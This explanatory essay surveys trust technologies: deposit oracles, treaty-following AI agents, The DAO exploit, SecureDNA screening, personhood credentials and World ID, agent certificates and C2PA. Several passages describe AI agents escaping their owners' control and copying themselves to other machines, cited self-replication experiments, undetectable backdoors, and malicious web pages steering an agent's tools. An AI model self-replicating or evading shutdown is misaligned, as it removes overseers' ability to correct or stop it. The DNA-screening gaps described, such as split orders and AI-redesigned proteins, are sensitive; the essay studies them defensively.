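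Suppose the oracle misjudges each fishing company 10 per cent of the time. A company that cooperates then loses its deposit, d, with probability 0.1, and one that defects loses it with probability 0.9. Defecting therefore costs an extra 0.8d on average. This must exceed the gain of 2 from defecting, so the deposit must be above 2.5. A company that cooperates then loses at least 0.25 on average to false accusations, out of a profit of 3. If the oracle is wrong a quarter of the time, the deposit must be above 4 and the average loss is at least 1. If it is wrong half the time, no deposit can deter defection.

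People can correct some of these errors. One oracle system gives anyone 48 hours to challenge an answer, and its token holders then vote on any dispute. This slows every decision and brings back human judges, though no single judge is in charge.

Liu and Green (2025) use a rental deposit as their example in *zk-agreements*. Their system keeps the terms of the lease off the public record, runs them as a program in a trusted execution environment, and has a smart contract divide the money according to the result. An evaluator still has to supply the facts, which can mean deciding whether to believe a tenant who says a stain was there when she moved in.

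### AI agents that follow a treaty

The threat of losing a deposit is unlikely to hold a great power to an arms treaty, and a smart contract could check little of what such a treaty covers. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states commit to treaties through their AI agents, which would follow a state's orders except where an order would breach a treaty the state had chosen to bind itself to. If such agents did much of a state's military, intelligence and economic work, its rivals might not need to monitor its orders so closely.

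The proposal depends on solving technical, legal and political problems. Before the promise could be binding, rivals would have to confirm which model the state was running. Attestation and fingerprints of the weights could help, but they would have to cover every later update too, since the state could retrain the model after an inspection.

They would also need evidence that the model refuses forbidden orders, including disguised ones. This is harder because, according to Allen and colleagues, there is no generally effective way to detect a back door, even with access to a model's weights. Both sides would also have to agree on whether the agents should interpret the treaty by the ordinary rules of international law or by special rules with a tribunal to settle disputes.

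Even a perfectly obedient agent could help break a treaty if its owner lied to it. A state might tell an agent that it was planning a civilian rocket launch, or divide a forbidden project into harmless-looking tasks. The agent faces much the same problem as a smart contract with a bad oracle. The state could also give the forbidden work to people or to undeclared AI agents, so rivals would still have to search for hidden computing. The proposal seems most useful where a state has to rely on declared AI agents, and least useful against a small secret project.

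### The DAO

The DAO, launched in 2016, is the best-known test of whether code can bind people. Short for "decentralised autonomous organisation", it was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum and had no managers. Investors sent it ether, Ethereum's currency, and received tokens that let them vote on which projects to fund. Slock.it, a German start-up, wrote most of the code. In the four weeks from 30 April, the fund raised about 12 million ether, which was roughly 14 per cent of all ether at the time and worth about $150 million. Under its published terms, the code took precedence over any description of it in words.

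An investor who disagreed with the others could leave by moving her share of the ether into a new fund. The contract did this in three steps:

1. It moved her share into the new fund.
2. It paid her any reward she was owed.
3. It set her balance to zero.

The second step contained the flaw. On Ethereum, a payment to a smart contract can cause the recipient's own code to run. An investor could therefore use a contract that submitted another request to leave when it received the reward. The DAO had not yet set her balance to zero, so it moved the same share a second time. If the share was 100 ether, ten nested requests would move 1,000. Setting the balance to zero before paying the reward would have prevented this.

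Programmers had begun to discuss this type of flaw in early June. On 12 June Slock.it said the flaw put none of The DAO's money at risk. On 17 June an attacker used the flaw to take about 3.6 million ether, worth more than $50 million. Volunteers then used it to move most of the remaining ether to safety.

The attacker could not spend the ether at once, because The DAO's rules locked it in the new fund for several weeks. Ethereum's developers first proposed that the computers running the network should refuse any transaction that moved it. They dropped this plan when researchers found it would let attackers overload those computers almost for free. The alternative was to change the record and move the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim what they had paid in.

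Supporters of the change argued that this was theft, whatever the code allowed, and that no investor had meant to agree to it. Ethereum was less than a year old and still experimental. Under Ethereum's plans, holders of ether would also gain voting power, so a thief with more than 4 per cent of the supply might have become a lasting danger. The change would not undo anyone else's transactions, and people who disliked it could keep running the old version.

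Opponents replied that investors had accepted terms that put the code first, and that people used a blockchain because nobody could change the record. They argued that Ethereum had worked correctly, so a rescue would bail out investors in one badly written program, including some leading developers. They also warned that if the community could reverse this transaction, governments might demand that it reverse others. In an anonymous letter, someone claiming to be the attacker said he had merely used a feature of the contract and threatened legal action.

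In an informal poll weighted by holdings of ether, about 87 per cent of the vote favoured the change, but the votes represented only about 5 or 6 per cent of all ether. The poll was not binding, so each operator had to choose which software to run, and most chose the new version. On 20 July 2016 the blockchain split in two. On the main chain, still called Ethereum, the investors could get their money back. A minority continued the original record as Ethereum Classic, which did not reverse the theft.

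Opponents were right that the reversal broke a promise, but the further reversals they feared did not follow. In November 2017 a user accidentally disabled code that many digital wallets shared, which froze about 514,000 ether. A poll the next year went against restoring it, and the ether stayed frozen. A smart contract on Ethereum therefore binds people very firmly in ordinary cases, but the people who run the network can still overrule it if the stakes are high enough and most of them agree. This hardly matters to two companies with a modest deposit, but two great powers that deposited a large part of the currency could not be sure the contract would stand.

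Programmers now know this flaw well, but new contracts contain others, and AI agents have become good at finding them. If nobody can change a contract, its parties cannot correct a mistake in it. Many later contracts therefore let their developers replace the code, but users then have to trust whoever holds the keys.

### Contracts and agents that nobody can stop

A contract that nobody can cancel also appeals to criminals, who cannot ask a court to enforce a deal and have good reason to distrust their partners. Ari Juels, Ahmed Kosba and Elaine Shi warned in 2016 that smart contracts could offer rewards for crimes and pay out automatically. One obstacle was that an ordinary smart contract cannot judge from a news report whether a crime took place. Allen and colleagues, whose survey Juels co-edited, think an AI model acting as an oracle could remove that obstacle. They worry about contracts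 that pay for vandalism, harassment, stolen company secrets or the names of whistleblowers.

They describe this as a future risk and give no example of such a contract in use. Investigators can already trace many payments on a blockchain and blacklist the money, though tools that hide payments make this harder. An oracle company could also have its model refuse suspicious requests. The model would need access to the contract's code, because a question about a news story may look harmless without it. But criminals could set up an oracle without these safeguards. If it were as reliable and hard to shut down as its designers hoped, refusals by other companies' models would matter much less.

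The survey also warns about AI agents that nobody can shut down. Someone might build one deliberately, or an agent might escape its owner's control and copy itself to other machines. Allen and colleagues think some of the necessary abilities are already emerging. In one experiment they cite, models made working copies of themselves on the same computer. In another, models completed many of the steps needed to spread to outside computers, such as renting a server, but not the whole process, and they struggled particularly with identity checks. Those tests used models from early 2025 or before, so they are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do now.

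Allen and colleagues are more sceptical of the claim that a cryptocurrency wallet makes an agent independent. A wallet lets it pay for things without asking a person each time, but whoever runs its computers can still switch them off. The agent could also lose access to its money. New systems for payments between agents mostly use tokens tied to the dollar, and the two largest issuers of such tokens can freeze them and sometimes do. An agent could avoid this by holding ether, but ether's value fluctuates widely.

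An agent seems most dangerous if it can keep finding new computers and earning money that nobody can freeze. The law might not help much, because US rules on moving money apply mainly to whoever operates a service, and if no person directs the agent, it is unclear whom a prosecutor could charge. Allen and colleagues treat detecting and stopping such agents as an open research problem, and do not estimate how likely such agents are.

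They suggest limiting what an agent can spend and automatically suspending its permissions if it behaves oddly. These limits have to be in place before the agent starts, and only help if its builder wants them. Somebody also has to decide what counts as odd and when to lift a suspension. Whoever can stop a misbehaving agent this way can also stop an honest one from keeping its promise.

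## Screening DNA orders without revealing them

A biologist who needs a piece of DNA can type its sequence into a website and get the molecule by post. DNA is a chain of chemical units called bases, which come in four kinds, written A, C, G and T. Companies called synthesis providers build these chains to order. Most customers want them for ordinary research, but a provider could unknowingly supply part of a dangerous virus. Few people have had the skill to misuse such an order, but governments increasingly worry that AI will help those who lack it.

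The obvious defence is to check every order against a list of dangerous sequences. IFP's *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a 2026 strategy from an American think tank, calls synthetic DNA the "highest-leverage chokepoint", because almost every way of engineering a pandemic germ needs it and only a few companies and countries supply complex genes. But both the orders and the list may need to stay secret. An order may describe a drug that the customer has not yet patented. The list may include newly discovered threats that few people know about, so publishing it could help the people it is meant to stop. Customers have to show their orders to any outside service that does the checking, and if providers do the checking themselves, each of them needs the list.

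### How SecureDNA compares two secrets

An international group of biologists and cryptographers launched SecureDNA, a free screening system, in late 2022. According to *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* (2024), it can check any order of 30 or more bases against a database of hazardous sequences without revealing the order or the database.

Hashing both the order and the list would not be enough. A stretch of 30 bases has 4^30 possible sequences, or about 1.15 × 10^18, and a machine that hashed a trillion each second could hash them all in 13 days. Anyone with the hashed list could therefore recover the original, just as Ben recovered Ana's bid. Ana solved this by adding a random number that only she knew, but that would not work here, because the same sequence must give the same code on both sides to produce a match. SecureDNA instead mixes in a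 secret key, k, which it divides among several servers.

For each order, the system works like this:

1. The provider's software cuts the order into short overlapping windows. An order of 1,000 bases contains 971 windows of 30.
2. It hashes each window s to get a number H(s), picks a random exponent r, and computes H(s)^r. Cryptographers call this blinding.
3. It sends H(s)^r to the key servers. Each raises it to a power that depends on its own share of k, and sends back the result.
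4. The software combines the replies to get H(s)^(rk).
5. It removes the blinding by raising this to the power 1/r, which leaves H(s)^k.
6. It sends H(s)^k to a database server, which holds H(h)^k for every listed hazard h and looks for a match.

An example with small numbers shows why this works. Suppose that after every multiplication we divide by 23 and keep only the remainder. If H(s) is 3 and r is 4, the blinded value is 3^4 = 81, which leaves 12. If k is 5, the key servers compute 12^5, which leaves 18. Powers of these numbers repeat every 11 steps, and 4 × 3 is one more than 11, so raising to the power 3 undoes raising to the power 4. The software computes 18^3 and gets 13, which is also the remainder of 3^5. It now has H(s)^k without having received k or sent H(s) to the servers.

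SecureDNA divides the key using a method invented by Adi Shamir. In a simple example, a straight line crosses the vertical axis at height 5, the key, and rises by 1 with each step to the right. Three servers hold the heights at the next three steps, 6, 7 and 8. Any two heights determine the line, but one height alone is consistent with every possible key. Twice the first height minus the second gives the key, 2 × 6 − 7 = 5, and the same rule works on exponents. The first server computes 12^6 and returns 9, and the second computes 12^7 and returns 16. The provider's software squares the first reply and divides by the second, which gives 18 without anyone having to put the key together.

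A key server that receives 12 cannot determine whether it came from 3 with r = 4 or from 2 with r = 10. Every possible hash could have produced 12 with some exponent, so the server learns nothing about the order, however powerful its computers. The database server receives 13, but without the key it cannot test guesses about which sequence gives 13. This second protection depends on the assumption that a certain mathematical problem, in practice one about elliptic curves, is too hard to solve. The provider learns whether its windows matched and never receives the list.

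Some information still leaks. The database server can detect when the same window comes up twice, because the window produces the same number each time. If enough key servers pooled their shares, they could reconstruct k, and anyone with both k and the database could use them to test guesses at sequences.

### Near matches and false alarms

The lookup finds only exact matches, because changing a single base changes the whole hash. Many mutated viruses can still function, so SecureDNA's curators also add predicted variants of each hazard. There are far too many variants to include them all, so the curators keep a secret selection and change it from time to time.

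Chance causes very few false alarms. If the list had a billion entries of 30 bases each, a random 30-base window would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of matching any of them. The 2024 paper applied the system to 67 million base pairs that providers in the United States, Europe and China had made. With a list of that size, the expected number of chance matches in the whole set would be about 0.06. False alarms are more likely to arise because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives, so the curators have to leave the shared stretches off the list.

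SecureDNA screens orders in nearly real time, according to *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, Romanik Romano and colleagues, 2025). A laboratory with permission to work on a listed germ can present a signed token that exempts its order, so the alarm does not delay legitimate vaccine work.

### Weak points outside the mathematics

Sherman and colleagues found a flaw in how SecureDNA's computers identified themselves to one another, though they did not break the cryptography. SecureDNA limits how many windows each provider may check, because otherwise someone could learn the list by submitting huge numbers of guesses. But the key servers and the database did not properly confirm who was asking. An attacker who lured an honest provider into connecting to a corrupted server could pose as that provider and get round the limits.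 The researchers built a working demonstration and proposed a fix, which SecureDNA adopted in version 1.1.0.

They also found that the design depends heavily on the SecureDNA Foundation, which generates the key, issues the certificates that identify each participant, and distributes the software. Dividing the key among servers protects it only if the foundation does not keep a copy.

SecureDNA's team replied that keeping the list secret was not very important, partly because public documents already describe most known hazards. They care more about keeping orders secret, since companies will not adopt a system that exposes their designs. Sherman and colleagues answered that if the list could be public, a much simpler design would work, in which each provider downloads the list and checks orders on its own machines without sending them elsewhere. The case for the elaborate protocol therefore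 depends on the need to hide a small part of the list, the new hazards and the choice of variants. That part may be worth protecting, but this is a narrower benefit than the name "privacy-preserving screening" suggests.

### Proteins redesigned by AI

Most screening tools look for sequences that resemble known hazards. AI can now design a protein with much the same shape and function as a natural one but a very different sequence. In a study published in *Science* in October 2025, a team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft used AI to produce more than 70,000 variants of 72 harmful proteins, on computers only. Existing screening tools failed to detect many of them. After the developers updated their software, it caught on average about 97 per cent of the variants judged most likely to work.

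The remaining 3 per cent is hard to interpret, because a computer predicted which proteins were "most likely to work". *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* points out that laboratories have confirmed the function of only some of these new proteins. But AI design has kept improving, and the repair was designed for the tools of 2025. In July 2026 many of the same researchers published another paper, *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Staff at Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit, think that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate without more repairs (Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*).

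*Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) proposes screening sequences by their predicted function instead of their similarity to known sequences. Only a tiny fraction of possible proteins work, and the physical constraints on those that do may be regular enough for a model to learn. The paper proposes starting with toxins, the easiest case, before moving on to more complex functions.

This would be awkward for SecureDNA's protocol, which can only check whether two numbers are equal, because a model that predicts function has to read the order. The provider could run the model itself, but then every provider would hold a program that recognises dangerous designs, which might be more sensitive than the hazard list. An outside service could run it on encrypted orders, but homomorphic encryption or multi-party computation would slow it down. A sealed chip would be faster, but would be secure only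 if attackers couldn't get physical access to it. For now, it seems sensible to use exact matching for known hazards and prediction as an additional check.

### What the law requires

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy requiring anyone with federal funding for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA only from approved suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the terms. Suppliers must check every order of 50 or more bases, verify the customer's identity, and report suspicious orders. The rules take full effect in October 2027. Researchers who break them can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. One researcher's violation can also count against a whole institution.

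Under the previous framework, from 2024, suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government laboratory, will test the screening services, partly with mock attacks. The health department will publish the list of approved suppliers, which must keep records for at least eight years, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*.

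The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening, and a later president could revise the policy. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend screening to the rest of the market. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American DNA manufacturers signed an open letter calling for mandatory screening (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Manufacturers that screen have a reason to support a mandate, because they currently compete with rivals that avoid the expense.

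The European Commission has proposed a Biotech Act that would require screening and reporting for certain high-risk products across the EU (White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*). The proposal, published by the Council of the EU, describes the present national rules as "divergent or absent". Britain has voluntary government guidance for everyone who makes or buys synthetic DNA there. In August 2026 ministers were considering a law that would make laboratories check their customers and inform the authorities, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026).

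### Orders that no screen sees

Even the best screening protocol fails if a buyer can order from a provider that does not screen, and cryptography cannot make providers use it. IFP estimates that roughly 80 per cent of commercial providers would have to screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. It argues that full coverage is unnecessary as long as outsiders cannot tell who screens. A buyer choosing blindly would then be screened four times out of five, and a refused order might bring a visit from the police. But honest buyers need a public list of approved suppliers to follow the American rules, and that list would reveal some of the providers that screen. Suppliers missing from the list may still screen, so outsiders would remain unsure about them, but there would be less uncertainty overall than IFP would like.

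Laboratories can also print DNA on a benchtop synthesiser, which Sherman and colleagues say can cost less than $50,000. The American policy requires new machines to run only jobs that a verified screening service has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University notes that this rule does not cover the many machines already in use, which the policy only encourages manufacturers to buy back (王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). A synthesiser's owner also has the time and privacy to tamper with it, much like the owner of a server with a sealed chip. Monrad and colleagues believe that nobody in the world works full-time on securing these machines.

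The policy exempts pieces under 50 bases, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT, one of SecureDNA's founders, worries that someone could divide an order among several suppliers so that each sees only short pieces. SecureDNA's threshold of 30 bases narrows this gap, because the system checks each window separately and can find a match without the whole gene. But lowering the threshold too far would cause false alarms. There are only about 1.1 × 10^12 possible sequences of 20 bases, so a list of a billion would match a random window about once in 1,100 tries, and a typical harmless order of 1,000 bases would set off an alarm. Monrad and colleagues report that screening only whole genes is already insufficient, because there are new ways to assemble DNA from short pieces. To recognise a divided order, suppliers would have to compare records, which again raises the problem of the customer's secrecy.

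### Checking a list that nobody may read

A secret list might have gaps or contain entries that do not belong there. Gaps are easier to look for, because an inspector can submit known hazards under a false name and see whether the screening flags them, as NIST plans to do. If a list lacked 5 per cent of the hazards she knew about, 60 random tests would find at least one gap 95 per cent of the time. She could not test for hazards that only the curators know.

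Improper entries are harder to find. A curator could add a rival's drug to the list, or a government could add a sequence it merely wanted to trace, and the alarm would show who was ordering it. Random tests would almost never hit such an entry. The provider knows what the customer ordered, so it can object if a harmless sequence sets off the alarm. But if the system reported the match to the authorities without telling the provider, nobody outside would notice.

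The curators could publish a commitment to each version of the list, so that they could not alter it before an inspection without being detected. Inspectors with security clearance could then read every entry in the committed version. They would spot a rival's drug on the list if they recognised it, but the public would have to trust the inspectors' findings.

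## Proving that a person or a camera is behind a message

Unlike a DNA supplier, which has good reason to ask for its customer's name, most websites only need to know that a real person is behind each account and that the same person isn't behind a thousand others. When the US Federal Communications Commission asked for public comments on net neutrality in 2017, bots sent in nearly 18 million. Websites have long tried to keep bots out with CAPTCHAs, puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for machines. But bot operators could always pay people a fraction of a cent to solve one, and AI models can now solve many of them.

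*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a credential that shows only that its holder is a person. Unlike a passport check, it lets her speak anonymously. An issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one credential. She can use it on any site, and nobody can use it to link her accounts on different sites, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records.

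### One person and two websites

Suppose Maria wants to join a political forum and a dating site. A system of this kind could work as follows:

1. Her phone picks a long random number, s, and sends the issuer a commitment to it.
2. The issuer checks that Maria is a real person who has not enrolled before, and signs the commitment.
3. When she joins the forum, her phone computes a tag from s and the forum's name.
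4. The phone sends the tag with a zero-knowledge proof that it comes from a secret whose commitment the issuer has signed.
5. The forum checks the proof and opens an account if it has not seen the tag before.

In one common design, the phone hashes the forum's name to a number and raises that number to the power s. SecureDNA uses the same arithmetic. For a small example, we again keep only the remainder after dividing by 23. Suppose the forum's name hashes to 3, the dating site's name hashes to 4, and s is 5. The forum's tag is 3^5 = 243, which leaves 13. The dating site's tag is 4^5 = 1,024, which leaves 12.

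If the forum bans Maria and she reapplies, her phone can only produce 13 again, so the forum turns her away. With numbers this small, the two sites could discover that 13 and 12 belong to the same person by trying all eleven possible values of s, but a real system has about 10^77, too many to try. The protection depends on the assumption that a mathematical problem, usually about elliptic curves, is hard to solve. If that assumption failed, the issuer would need new signatures, and anyone who had kept old tags could link them.

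The issuer cannot link the accounts either, because the proof reveals neither the commitment nor the signature. This works only if s is random and stays on the phone. If s were her nine-digit passport number, the forum could find it by trying every possible number, as Ben did with Ana's bid.

Adler and colleagues sketch a variant in which the issuer publishes a list of public keys, one per person, and Maria proves that she has the private key to one of them. Anyone can then count the keys. If a country of 20 million people had 30 million keys on its list, the issuer would have to account for the extra 10 million, although nobody could tell which keys were false.

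A lost phone causes trouble in either version. If the issuer keeps no record of which credential is Maria's, it cannot cancel the one on the lost phone, and if it gives her another, she may end up with two. Credentials that expire after a few months limit the damage. But if she gets a new secret at each renewal, her tags change and the forum's ban lapses, and if she keeps the old one, a thief who copied it can still compute her tags.

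Cryptography doesn't help the issuer decide whether Maria is a new person. The issuer could check her identity documents, but about 850 million people have none. It could ask existing members to vouch for her, though someone with several separate circles of friends might enrol several times. It could also scan her fingerprints or irises, which nearly everyone has, but people cannot replace these if the data leak.

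### World ID

The largest system, World ID, distinguishes people by their irises. Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, developed it around a device called the Orb. The Orb photographs a person's face and irises and turns the iris pattern into a code, which the system compares with everyone else's. (*Personhood credentials* had some co-authors from OpenAI, but it states that they do not endorse World ID.) World announced 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. By February 2026 it had over 17 million verified people and nearly 40 million app users, according to Biometric Update. The verified people make up about 0.2 per cent of the world's population.

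Comparing each newcomer with everyone already enrolled requires a very low error rate. Suppose the codes of two different people match by chance once in a billion comparisons. A newcomer would then have a 1.7 per cent chance of being wrongly refused if 17 million people had enrolled, and would almost certainly be refused if 8 billion had.

The system also has to store the codes in some form. From July 2023 to May 2024 it stored them as plain text in a database, and the Bavarian data-protection authority, BayLDA (2025), reprimanded the Worldcoin Foundation for this. The foundation then split each code into pieces and used multi-party computation to compare the codes. One of the parties was its own subsidiary, and its contracts with the subsidiary and with Tools for Humanity included a penalty for merging the pieces. This protects the codes well against a thief who breaks into one company,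 but less well against the companies themselves.

The foundation argued that the codes were not personal data, because it had no names to go with them. BayLDA disagreed, and in December 2024 it ordered the foundation to erase the codes and pieces collected so far, obtain explicit consent in future, and let users have their data deleted. World appealed, as Euronews (2024) reported.

The right to deletion conflicts with the rule of one credential per person, because someone whose iris code has been deleted can enrol again as a new person. World could cancel the old credential when it deletes the code, but it would then need a record of which credential belongs to which iris, and its system is meant to avoid keeping one.

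Other authorities have objected mostly to how World recruits people, which for years it did by paying them in its own cryptocurrency. Torpey (2026), in *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, lists orders from Hong Kong, Kenya and the Philippines, and The Record's *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* (2025) reports another.

| Date | Authority | Order | Main reason |
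|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Hong Kong privacy commissioner | Stop scanning | Excessive collection of face and iris images |
| December 2024 | BayLDA | Erase data and obtain explicit consent | No valid legal basis |
| May 2025 | Kenyan High Court | Delete data | Tokens induced consent |
| October 2025 | Philippine privacy commission | Stop collecting | Tokens unduly influenced consent |
| November 2025 | Thai data-protection committee | Stop, and delete 1.2 million scans | Tokens meant consent was not free |

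The Thai regulators were also troubled that the system refused to scan anyone twice, according to The Nation's *Thailand orders halt to iris-scan crypto scheme, deletes 1.2m biometric records*. They took this as a sign that World was identifying people, but any system that limits each person to one credential has to refuse repeat scans. ForkLog reported that the regulators also found that some people had passed on to others the tokens they received for being scanned. It looks as though somebody was paying people to be scanned, and a person who sells her tokens may well sell her credential too.

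World planned to return to Spain in February 2026, offering services and subscriptions instead of tokens. The Spanish data-protection agency, AEPD (2026), warned that the plan might break EU law, though it did not find that World had broken it. The agency thought the iris code was probably biometric data, since its purpose was to check that a person had not registered before, and it wanted World to consider an alternative without biometrics. MLex's *'Tools for Humanity' Spanish relaunch postponed due to privacy concerns, DPA says* (2026) reports that the relaunch was postponed.

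World also sells to employers. In 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup transferred $25.6 million after a video call on which everyone else was a deepfake. World ID for Zoom, which became generally available in October 2026, compares the Orb's photograph with a live selfie and with frames from the call, then puts a "Human" badge on the caller's picture. Each check is valid for 24 hours, or up to 30 days if the employer chooses. The badge shows that a caller is human, but a company that wants to prevent a fraud like Arup's also needs to know whether the caller is its finance director. Torpey notes that some of the first firms to try the product had bought World's token, directly or through their cryptocurrency arms, so their interest is rather weak evidence of demand.

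### Identity wallets and age checks

EU law requires every member state to offer its citizens a digital identity wallet by the end of 2026. A wallet holds credentials such as a driving licence and can reveal a single fact from them, such as that the holder is over 18. The standard wallet credentials carry ordinary signatures, so two sites that see the same signature can tell they have the same visitor. Issuers can stop sites from linking visits on their own by handing out batches of single-use credentials, each with a different signature. But the issuer can still link the visits if the sites share their records with it, so this does not meet the requirements set by Adler and colleagues.

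Zero-knowledge proofs would close this gap. Many passports contain a chip with the holder's date of birth, signed by the government. A phone can prove that some government signed a date of birth and that this date is at least 18 years ago, without revealing the date or the signature. World released free software for such proofs in September 2026 (McConvey (2026), in *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*). But if the proof reveals only age, one adult could supply it to a thousand children. A site can prevent this by also asking for a tag like Maria's, which limits each adult to one account.

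### Rented credentials, exclusion and coercion

A personhood credential shows that a person enrolled, but it doesn't show whether a person is typing. Maria could let an AI model write all her messages on the dating site, and the site's operators might never know. Adler and colleagues accept this because they want to limit how many people one person can pretend to be.

This limit makes large attacks much more expensive but does less to stop small ones. At a tenth of a cent per CAPTCHA, 18 million fake comments cost $18,000. If the Commission had accepted one comment per credential, the attacker would have had to rent 18 million credentials, which at $5 each would have cost $90 million. But 5,000 accounts, enough to dominate many local debates, would cost only $25,000, and the same credentials would work on other sites the next day.

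Someone who rents out her credential risks being banned from a site for what the renter does there, but this matters little if she never meant to use the site. Issuers can also make holders confirm from time to time that they still have their credentials, for example with a selfie, but a rental business can pay holders to take the selfie too.

Some people will have no credential, because refugees often lack papers and older people may find the procedure too difficult. Adler and colleagues reply that the alternative may be worse, because sites overrun by bots could demand full identification, and about 3.3 billion people have no official digital identity to use online. They also recommend keeping the credentials optional. But once most honest users have one, people will start to suspect those who don't, and the credential can become compulsory in practice.

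A single issuer could give credentials to people who don't exist, or refuse them to a government's critics, locking those critics out of every site that required one. Adler and colleagues therefore prefer several issuers, each giving a person only one credential. With four issuers, an attacker could open four accounts on a site, which is too few to flood it, and a person whom one issuer refused could try the others. Having several issuers helps little, though, if the main sites accept credentials from only one.

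The tags that make bans effective can also be used as evidence that an account belongs to a particular person. If the police force Maria to unlock her phone and then copy s from it, they can compute her tag for any site. If the forum hands over its records, they can find her account, and she can no longer plausibly deny that it is hers. Storing s in a chip from which it can't be copied helps only a little, because anyone who controls the unlocked phone can use the chip to produce the tags. A dissident may be safer with an account that has no credential.

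### AI agents that act for people

Many accounts will soon belong to AI agents that openly identify themselves as AI. Someone selling a bicycle on a second-hand market may not mind bargaining with an agent, but she will mind if all five agents bidding for it work for one buyer, who uses four of them to make low offers and persuade her that the bicycle is worth less. If each agent has to show a tag from its owner's personhood credential, the market can see that the five share an owner without learning who he is, and can suspend him if his agents cheat. To sue him, however, the seller would need his name, which the credential does not provide.

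Owners may also want to control what an agent can do, and agents now pick up new tools as they work. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, March 2026) proposed a certificate that ties an agent to a person or organisation, a particular model and a fixed set of tools. The certificate contains a hash of the tool list, which gives the name, version, permissions and code hash of each tool.

A person or organisation signs the first agent's certificate. That agent can sign certificates for helpers, but it cannot give them wider permissions than its own. Each certificate also limits how many more levels of helpers can follow, and the limit falls by at least one at each level. An agent with a limit of two can appoint a helper with a limit of one. That helper can appoint another with a limit of zero, which cannot appoint any.

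When an agent asks for access to, say, a company's code, the service follows the signatures back to a root it trusts and confirms that the limits narrow at each step. It hashes the agent's current tools and compares the result with the certificate. It then checks that the agent's permissions cover the request and that nobody has revoked the certificate.

Suppose a company has certified an agent to write and test code, and the agent then installs a web browser from a plug-in marketplace. An ordinary certificate would remain valid because the agent still has the same name and key. With Zhou's certificate, the hash no longer matches, and the service refuses access until the company approves the browser. This works only if the service receives an accurate list of the agent's current tools, since an attacker who controls the agent could leave the browser out.

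The hash covers the tools but not the conversation, which changes with every message. A malicious web page can therefore still cause the agent to misuse a tool it is allowed to have. Zhou proposes a signed log, chained by hashes like a blockchain, so that investigators can trace the damage afterwards. For closed-source tools, the hash also covers only the public description, so the supplier can change the code unnoticed.

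A checker can confirm which model an agent runs by using attestation or by rerunning some of the agent's recorded answers. As with the segments of a training run, 300 matching reruns would make her 95 per cent confident that at most about 1 per cent of the answers came from something else. But the same model can give different answers to the same question, and Zhou found a 5.8-fold difference in reproducibility among nine models, so rerunning works much better for some models than for others.

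The basic certificate check takes about 97 microseconds. A slower version takes 13.8 milliseconds and lets an agent prove that it has a permission without showing its whole tool list. In trials with groups of 5 to 20 agents, the system caught all seven types of attack without a false alarm. However, Zhou chose both the attacks and the defence, and outsiders might find other attacks.

### Cameras that sign their pictures

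Cameras can sign pictures much as people sign messages. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose supporters include Adobe, the BBC, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. When someone takes a picture, the camera hashes it and writes a record containing the hash and details such as the time and camera model. The camera signs this record with a private key stored in its hardware, then attaches the record to the file with a certificate that links the key to the manufacturer.

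If an editor crops the picture, its hash no longer matches the one in the first record. The editing software therefore writes a second record with the new hash, a note of the crop and a reference to the first record, and signs it with its own key. A newspaper can then follow the signatures back to the camera to see which devices and programs signed the file, which changes they recorded, and that nobody has altered the file since the last signature.

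A signing camera's record does not show whether a picture matches its caption. People have passed off scenes from a video game as pictures of a war. If someone used a signing camera to photograph the game on a good screen, the record would be valid, just as an oracle can faithfully pass on a false report. A true picture can also do harm. In an example from Adler and colleagues, Alice has AI-run accounts repeatedly post a real, embarrassing photograph of Bob, and nothing about the photograph reveals the campaign.

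A camera's software can also sign something it should not, even when nobody has stolen a key or broken the signature scheme. In September 2025 a photographer showed that Nikon's Z6III would sign a picture it had not taken. Its multiple-exposure mode accepted an unsigned file from elsewhere as one of the two images it combined, and the camera signed the result as its own. Nikon suspended the service and revoked all the certificates it had issued, so honest photographers lost the assurance on pictures they had already taken.

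Most viewers never see these records. Some websites remove such data from every upload, partly to protect users who do not want to publish where they took a picture. When the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-made video with a C2PA record to eight social platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and only in a description they had to open.

Losing a record matters less to a photographer who wants people to believe her, because she can send the original to anyone who asks. She could also attach a personhood credential to show that a human made the picture, without giving her name. But if a record labels a video as AI-made, a forger can easily delete the record.

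The EU's AI Act nevertheless depends on labels. It requires companies that offer generative AI to mark the output so that software can detect it, and those who use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that they did. The Act set a start date of 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed giving generators already on the market until February 2027 to add the marks. The Act does not require C2PA, but the first draft of a code of practice for companies called for both signed records and watermarks, because a watermark is part of the content and remains if someone deletes the record.

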